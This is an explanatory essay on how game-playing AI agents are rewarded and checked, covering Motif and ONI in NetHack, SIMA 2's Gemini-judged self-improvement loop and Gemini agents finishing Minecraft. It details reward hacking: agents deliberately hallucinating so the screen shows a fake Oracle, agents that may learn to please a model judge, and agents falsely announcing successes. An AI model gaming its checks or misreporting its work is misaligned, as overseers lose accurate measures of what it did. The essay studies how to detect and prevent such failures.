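The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. The agent receives 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing before that. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Agents trained on the sum of the task's reward and Motif's reward succeeded about 30 percent of the time.

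The researchers looked at how the successful agents played and found that these agents almost never went past the first level.

Pierluca D'Oro's post *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack* (2023) explains the success condition. The environment declared the task solved when the symbol for the Oracle was in a cell near the agent's symbol. But when a character in NetHack hallucinates, the screen displays monsters as other creatures, chosen at random. The agents had learned to exploit this:

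1. The agent stays alive on the first level, for thousands of turns if necessary, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate.
3. It lets another monster come near and does not attack it.
4. At some point the screen displays that monster as the Oracle, and the environment declares the task solved.

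The last step can work 30 percent of the time because pressing Enter changes the monster's hallucinated appearance without any game time passing. The agent can press it repeatedly while the monster has no chance to strike. One of the paper's two lead authors found this explanation after a reader questioned the success rate in the comments on *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*. The reader noted that the game has about 385 kinds of monster, so an agent would need about 137 turns beside one for a 30 percent chance of seeing the Oracle. A beginner would rarely survive that long. If each press of Enter picks one of 385 kinds at random, 1,000 presses give a 93 percent chance of success. By default, the environment deducts 0.001 points for an action that takes no game time, so the agent would lose one point out of 50 for those presses.

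### How the exploit depended on the rewards

| Reward | Result on the Oracle task |
|---|---|
| The task's reward only | Never succeeded and learned nothing useful |
| Motif's reward only | Never found the Oracle; explored and fought cautiously |
| Both | Succeeded about 30% of the time, by hallucinating |
| Both, with a reworded prompt for the language model | Learned to go down the dungeon to the Oracle |

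Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that cause no trouble separately lead to unwanted behaviour when added together. The task's success condition was already flawed before the rewards were combined. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never exploited it because they never learned to do anything. Adding Motif's reward taught agents to survive and fight, which they needed for both the exploit and the real task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case among other anecdotes, reports a similar explanation, that the added reward made the agent's search more powerful and exposed it to rarer parts of the game.

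The weights also meant that Motif's reward could do little to discourage the trick. The researchers multiplied the task's reward by 10 and Motif's by 0.1, so meeting the condition earned 500, while a message that the reward model rated one standard deviation above average earned 0.1 the first time it appeared. Ignoring discounting, an agent would need 5,000 such messages to earn as much as it would from one false Oracle.

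The reworded prompt asked for the same comparison, but it called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which one showed improvement and told the model to comment on uncertainty. The two prompts gave similar results on the score task. On the Oracle task, the original prompt led the agent to hallucinate in the game, while the reworded prompt led it to the intended solution. This difference is hard to explain or predict from the wording. The faulty success condition was still in place, so the exploit remained possible under the reworded prompt.

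The success rate alone would not have shown any of this. Larger versions of Llama 2 also led to more consistent success on the original Oracle task, but their agents may have been better either at finding the Oracle or at hallucinating it.

### What the screen displays and what is true

In Crafter, the screen displays the actual map, apart from darkness, so a test of the picture and a test of the game usually agree. NetHack's screen displays what the character perceives. In simplified code, these are the condition that the task used and the one that it needed:

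```python
# Tests what the screen displays
def oracle_displayed(screen):
    return any(screen.symbol_at(cell) == ORACLE
               for cell in cells_near(screen.agent_cell))

# Tests what is true in the game
def oracle_reached(game):
    return any(monster.kind == ORACLE
               and near(monster.cell, game.agent_cell)
               for monster in game.monsters_on_level)
```

The first function can be wrong when the agent is hallucinating. It returns true if the agent stands near a newt that looks like the Oracle, and false if the agent has reached the Oracle but the screen displays the Oracle as a yeti. The second function is correct in both cases.

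Klissarov and colleagues used a simpler fix, a version of the task called "oracle-sober" that also requires that the agent not be hallucinating, a condition the game reports at the bottom of the screen. Agents trained on both rewards could still solve this version, though less often. So Motif does help agents find the real Oracle, but the original 30 percent overstates how much.

The repair removes the one cause of false appearances that the researchers found. It would not help if another effect changed the display. The function that reads the game's own record works without a list of such effects, but someone has to write code to extract that record, because the environment mostly gives agents what a human player could see.

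Logging the dungeon level at each success would have been a simpler safeguard and would have exposed the problem without anyone watching the agents play. The environment already reports the level, and the Oracle never appears on the first four levels, so a success on the first level has to be false.

Testing the display is correct when the goal is to see something, such as Pappalardo and colleagues' goal of seeing a skeleton. But a vision-language model that receives only the screen has to judge every goal from the display, including goals about the agent's actual location.

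### ONI: labelling messages during training

Motif needs a large collection of varied messages before training starts. Klissarov and colleagues collected these by having other agents play for a billion steps with the game's score as reward. So even for a task like finding the Oracle, whose own reward is too sparse to learn from, they relied on a second, much denser reward. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2025) removed the need for the advance collection, the extra billion steps and the score.

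ONI labels messages while the agent is learning. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, runs on a separate machine and labels new messages, starting with the most recent, and the agent keeps playing without waiting. In 2 billion steps, which take about 20 hours, the model labels about 810,000 messages, or one for every 2,500 steps. The game runs at 80 to 95 percent of its normal speed.

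Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the labels into reward:

| Version | What the language model decides | Reward for a message |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether one message is helpful | 1 if its stored label is "helpful"; 0 if it is "unhelpful" or there is no label yet |
| Classification | Whether one message is helpful | 1 if a network trained on the labels gives "helpful" a probability above 0.5; otherwise 0 |
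| Ranking | Which of two messages is better | A number learned with the same loss as Motif's |

All three methods divide the reward by N(m)³, as Motif does. Suppose the language model has labelled "You kill the newt!" as helpful, and the agent then kills its first gecko. Retrieval gives no reward until the language model has labelled the new message, while the classifier will probably recognise the similarity and reward it at once. Only ranking can distinguish finding 3 pieces of gold from finding 300 if both messages are labelled helpful.

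Classification matched Motif on the score and on reaching the third and fourth levels, and did somewhat worse on the Oracle task. Retrieval was usually close behind. Ranking was not significantly better than classification, despite its finer scale. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because their agents stay in the earliest part of the game, where the same few messages keep coming up. With only 1 percent of the labels, retrieval did much worse on the Oracle task, while classification did about as well as before.

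Ranking also depended on which messages the language model compared, and it failed to learn when the researchers stored each distinct message only once. The blank message, which agents see most often, was then just one of about 70,000 messages and rarely came up in a comparison, so the reward model probably had too little information about it.

With no task reward, classification beat Motif on three of the four measures of progress, which were gold, experience, depth and area explored.

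The team also built a faster variant of ELLM for comparison, because the original would have needed billions of queries. The variant adds up numerical representations of the words in a message, does the same for a sentence describing the goal, and bases the reward on how similar the two sums are. It came close to Motif and ONI on the standard tasks, so these tasks may require little more than recognising words such as "kill" and "gold". The variant also depended on dividing by N(m)³, without which it never succeeded on any of the three tasks with sparse rewards.

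The variant produced nearly identical agents for two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. This is presumably because the two sentences mention many of the same things, and adding up words doesn't preserve which ones the "never" applies to. ONI's retrieval version produced one agent that concentrated on gold and another that concentrated on fighting.

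The Oracle results are hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues kept the original success condition, although the code that Klissarov and colleagues published includes a corrected task, "oracle-sober". Zheng and colleagues noted that agents can exploit the original condition, but said that the task is still challenging and has a sparse reward. The reported success rates therefore measure how often the Oracle's symbol appeared near the agent. ONI's ranking version also used the prompt that had led Motif's agents to hallucinate, so Motif's lead over classification on this task may only mean that its agents were better at hallucinating.

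## SIMA 2: one model sets tasks and another scores them

A program can read NetHack's record of where the Oracle is, but outside programs can't read such a record in most commercial video games. An agent learning to play them sees only the screen, and so does any program that checks its success. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025 (*SIMA 2*, 2025), learns under these conditions. One Gemini model sets its tasks, another scores videos of its attempts, and SIMA 2, itself a version of Gemini, trains on the results.

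### From pixels to key presses

SIMA 2 receives an instruction and a stream of video frames. It writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse clicks and movements. It can also reason in writing or talk to the user. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius calls playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode".

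The technical report *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the training. The team first trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, to imitate recorded human play. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks, each with a saved game state, an instruction and a program to verify success. People who were placed in random game states suggested most of these tasks. The team found more by running the verification programs over recorded human play. Wherever a program detected a success, the team paired that goal with a game state from nearby in the recording. This is another way of naming goals after the fact, and it means the goal can probably be reached from the starting state.

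Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2 percent of the automatically checked tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 percent. SIMA 2 about doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to that of experienced players. In Minecraft, which was not among its training games, it completed tasks from 26 of the 50 types tested, compared with two for SIMA 1.

### What counts as success in the tests

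The team measured these results with three kinds of success check.

| Check | What it reads | Where the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The environment's internal state | Research environments and Minecraft |
| Screen-reading program | Text and colours on the screen, and the agent's key presses and mouse movements | Eight commercial games |
| Human raters | A video of the attempt | Six commercial games |

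The screen-reading programs rely on messages and menus that a game already displays. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (SIMA Team, 2024), the report on SIMA 1, gives examples of tasks they can check, such as "mine carbon" and "open the exosuit menu" in the space game No Man's Sky. No game displays a message for "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", so a task like that needs human raters. Raters sometimes disagree, so the team collects five independent ratings per video. If each rater were right 85 percent of the time and the majority decided, the verdict would be right 97 percent of the time, but only if the raters didn't tend to make the same mistakes, as they might when an ambiguous camera angle misleads all five.

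If a program reports success as soon as the right text appears, an agent can easily pass by accident. An agent that presses keys at random will eventually open the exosuit menu, then close it a moment later. SIMA 2's tests therefore require the text to stay on the screen for several seconds in tasks where that makes sense. An agent can meet this condition by pausing once it has finished, which one pressing random keys seldom does.

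Persistence doesn't help when the game itself keeps a message on the screen. Suppose an agent told to mine carbon simply mines everything within reach. It will hit carbon eventually, and the message may linger while the agent moves on to the next rock. For some tasks, the team also limits how many actions the agent may take after completing the task. This removes successes that an agent passes through on the way to something else. The following invented attempts at opening the menu illustrate the difference:

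| Attempt | Text appears | Text persists | Few actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the menu and waits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Opens and closes the menu while pressing keys at random | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Opens the menu and keeps clicking around in it | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The limit on later actions can also cause an agent to fail if it completes the task and then looks around. The team accepts this because an agent that can't detect when it has finished is hard to instruct. If it wanders off after each task, the next instruction starts from the wrong place. SIMA 2's training data included examples of standing still after a task, which may explain part of its lead over SIMA 1 on these tasks.

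Other rules cover what the agent does before it completes the task. In the tests of SIMA 1, human judges failed an agent that did irrelevant things first, even if it later completed the task. In some research environments, touching the wrong object meant immediate failure. Without such rules, an agent could try everything until something worked. An agent can also sometimes guess the task without the instruction, for example in a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, so the SIMA 1 team wanted scenes that allow several different tasks.

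SIMA 2's tests also include many more sequences of tasks, in which the agent gets each instruction only after completing the previous one and must complete them all. Suppose one agent succeeds by accident at 20 percent of single tasks, while a skilled one succeeds at 80 percent. If the tasks are independent, the first agent completes a sequence of three 0.8 percent of the time and the second 51 percent. The skilled agent's success rate is 4 times as high on single tasks and 64 times as high on the sequence.

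### The self-improvement loop

People had to write or perform every check described so far. For learning in a new game, the team replaced them with Gemini:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, gives SIMA 2 an instruction that is likely to be achievable from the current state of a running game.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. A separate Gemini model, the reward model, rates the video of the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
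4. The attempt and its score go into a bank of experience.
5. SIMA 2 trains on this experience, and the improved agent plays the next round.

Unlike ELLM's proposer, SIMA 2's task setter needs no hand-written captioner. It runs alongside the live game and can change the task as the situation changes. If the agent wanders from the berry bushes into a wood, the setter can switch the task from berries to sticks.

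The team can also steer the setter through its prompt. Given the agent's recent scores, the setter can assign more practice on weak skills. It can also follow the agent's results within an episode and look for tasks that are interesting and likely to bring learning progress. Unlike MAGELLAN, it has no trained predictor of learning progress and relies on the scores and a description of what the team wants.

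In this arrangement, the reward model affects which tasks the agent practices as well as the reward it receives. If the model wrongly passes attempts at a skill, the setter may move on before the agent has learned it. If it wrongly fails every attempt, the setter may keep assigning a task the agent can already do. The team doesn't report how many of the setter's tasks were impossible or premature, so we can't compare SIMA 2 with ELLM on this measure.

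The report also doesn't specify how the scores are used in training. SIMA 2 might imitate only its successful attempts, or learn from all of them in proportion to their scores. Imitating only successes, as in VLAW, would give the agent less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors.

### What a score of 50 means

The scoring rubric includes whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. Directness plays a role similar to the evaluation suite's limits on irrelevant actions, but combining it with completion in one number makes the threshold harder to interpret.

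Suppose the rubric gave up to 60 points for completion and 40 for directness (invented weights), and two agents were told to put out a campfire. One walks straight to the fire but stops while it is still burning. It might earn 20 points for partial completion and 40 for directness. The other wanders for a minute and then puts the fire out, earning 60 points for completion and none for directness. Both score 60 and count as successful. A rubric can prevent this by capping the score of an unfinished task below 50, but the team hasn't published the rubric's wording.

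The team arrived at the rubric by adjusting the prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of video pairs. If people preferred video a to video b, the judge agrees with them when

S(a) − S(b) > 0,

where S is the score. This tests the order of the scores but not their level. Adding 20 points to every score would leave each difference unchanged, yet every video that had scored between 30 and 49 would now pass. Agreement on pairs therefore can't establish that 50 is the right place for the line. The team also collected yes-or-no success ratings from people, which could settle this, but it describes the rubric's calibration only in terms of pairs.

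### ASKA: from a quarter of the tasks to all of them

The main experiment used ASKA, a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. SIMA 2 had never trained on it. The game had been available only since June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained much less about it than about Minecraft.

The team first used a fixed set of tasks, without the task setter, to measure improvement separately from the choice of tasks. The tasks included gathering berries, putting out a campfire, going closer to a rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At the start, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of play and training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. These scores are presumably averages over several attempts, so a score above 50 doesn't mean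 every attempt succeeded.

The reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so higher scores could mean that agents had learned the tasks or only that they had learned to produce what the reward model scores highly. The robot arm that never placed its nut on the peg is an extreme example of the second, since its judge's reward also kept rising. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, warns that agents can exploit loopholes in the wording of a model judge's instructions. SIMA 2's judge rates a video, which gives the agent less opportunity to raise its score through text. But the agent could still learn to stop where the video looks right, for instance when the rain collector is large on the screen but behind a fence.

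The agent's higher average score in the comparison with experienced players may reflect tidier play more than greater skill. The rubric penalises unnecessary actions, and experienced players may pause, look around or take a detour. The agent could drop such habits over several rounds of training against the rubric, while the players presumably had no reason to.

Some of the improvement is certainly real. The team shows the trained agent recognising a rain collector, an object it hadn't known, and extinguishing a campfire, which it couldn't do before. The low starting point also left plenty of room for real improvement. But we can't tell from the scores how much of the rise from under a quarter of the tasks to all of them came from such skills.

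### A test without the judge

A second experiment added the task setter, prompted to focus on skills that help a player advance in ASKA, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. SIMA 2 struggled at first with the crafting menu, which differs from the menus in its training games. The setter assigned more practice on it, and the agent eventually learned to use it.

The team then tested the agent on ASKA's technology tree, the chain of things a player must gather and make to unlock later ones. The tested part ends with summoning the first villager. A person gave the agent instructions one at a time, and within an hour it had built a shelter, much further along the chain than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2 got.

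This is better evidence than the scores because the game itself enforces the prerequisites, and the reward model had no part in deciding how far the agent got. To place a shelter, an agent needs the materials and has to get through the menus, not just stand in a plausible spot. Each step either changes the game or doesn't.

The test answers the objection only in part:

- It involved a different agent from the one in the fixed-task experiment, trained on different tasks, so it can't confirm those scores.
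- The person giving the instructions supplied the order of the steps. The test therefore measures whether the agent can carry out each step, and says little about whether it could work out the prerequisites alone.
- Whoever gives the instructions can rephrase or repeat one that fails. The team doesn't describe any rules for this, or report how many times it ran the test.

The screen-reading tests the team had already written for ASKA would have been a more direct check. The team used them to compare SIMA 1 with the original SIMA 2 but didn't report how the self-improved agents did on them. If those results had risen along with the reward model's scores, it would be hard to argue that the agents had only learned to do what the reward model scores highly. People could also have rated a sample of the final videos without knowing which version of the agent produced them.

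### Training in generated worlds

The team also ran the loop in Genie 3, a model that generates a world from a text description or an image and draws each new frame in response to the player's key presses. These worlds have no inventory or list of objects, so nobody can write a ground-truth check for a task like "find the lollipop in the candy store". The lollipop exists only in the generated frames, and having a model or person watch the video is almost the only way to judge whether the agent found it.

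SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, mostly on tasks that involved finding something and walking to it. Its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. The team then tested the agent in natural landscapes it had not practised in, with tasks such as going to a red mushroom. The practised agent did better than the original SIMA 2 on most of these tasks too.

The transfer is good evidence that the agent hadn't simply memorised the city scenes. It is weaker evidence that the agent hadn't learned to exploit the reward model's errors, since the same reward model scored both sets. If the reward model passes any video that ends with the target in the middle of the screen, an agent that learns this in a candy store can use it just as well in a forest. Telling real success from apparent success would require a different reward model.

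### Later work at Google DeepMind

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's homepage still presented SIMA 2 as its SIMA agent. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) had announced a successor to the Genie 3 world model in October. According to The Indian Express's *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, the new model can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. This affects which goals an agent can practise. Fetching an object and bringing it back, for example, makes sense only if the starting place still looks the same when the agent returns.

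Genie 4 also uses a Gemini model to split a goal into steps and verify that actions succeed, according to *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4*. If related models help run the world, set the tasks and score the results when training agents, they may all make the same mistake about what a finished task looks like.

A Minecraft project from the same month took the opposite approach to checking success. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Like Voyager, the agents played by writing JavaScript programs and reading the text that came back, without seeing the screen. They divided the work among themselves. After 1 hour and 42 minutes they lit a portal to the Nether, a dangerous underworld they had to pass through to reach the dragon, without the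 human help that Voyager had needed. They won after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths, the first time AI agents had finished Minecraft on their own from start to end.

The game server logs the dragon's defeat as an achievement, so no model had to judge whether it had happened. The log is exact, but it covers only events that the game's makers chose to record. It would have no entry for most tasks that SIMA 2's setter proposes, such as going closer to a particular building.

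The agents also had to check their own progress, and some made mistakes. One agent's program falsely announced a success in the team chat. The agent retracted it two minutes later and blamed an "unguarded script branch", meaning a part of the program that posted the message without first testing whether it was true. ELLM's check likewise counted attempts as successes. Another agent reported returning with twelve units of blaze powder, an ingredient the team needed, one second after burning to death. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. A fifth agent, which never played, compared the players' claims with the record and looked for exploited flaws in the evaluation, but found none.

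These errors did little harm because the agents were not in training and received no reward for announcing a success. In SIMA 2's loop, a false success that the reward model fails to detect becomes training data, and the next version of the agent may be more likely to repeat it.

The four agents also had trouble with a prerequisite. Ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, so the team had to destroy them first. No agent identified the crystals as the reason the dragon stayed at full health until about 21 hours into the run. Players' guides to Minecraft explain this, and the model's training data very likely included some of them. Like ELLM's Codex with the wood pickaxe, the model may have had the knowledge but not used it when it was needed. Unlike Codex, these agents could inspect the dragon's health, notice that their attacks had no lasting effect and look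 for the cause.
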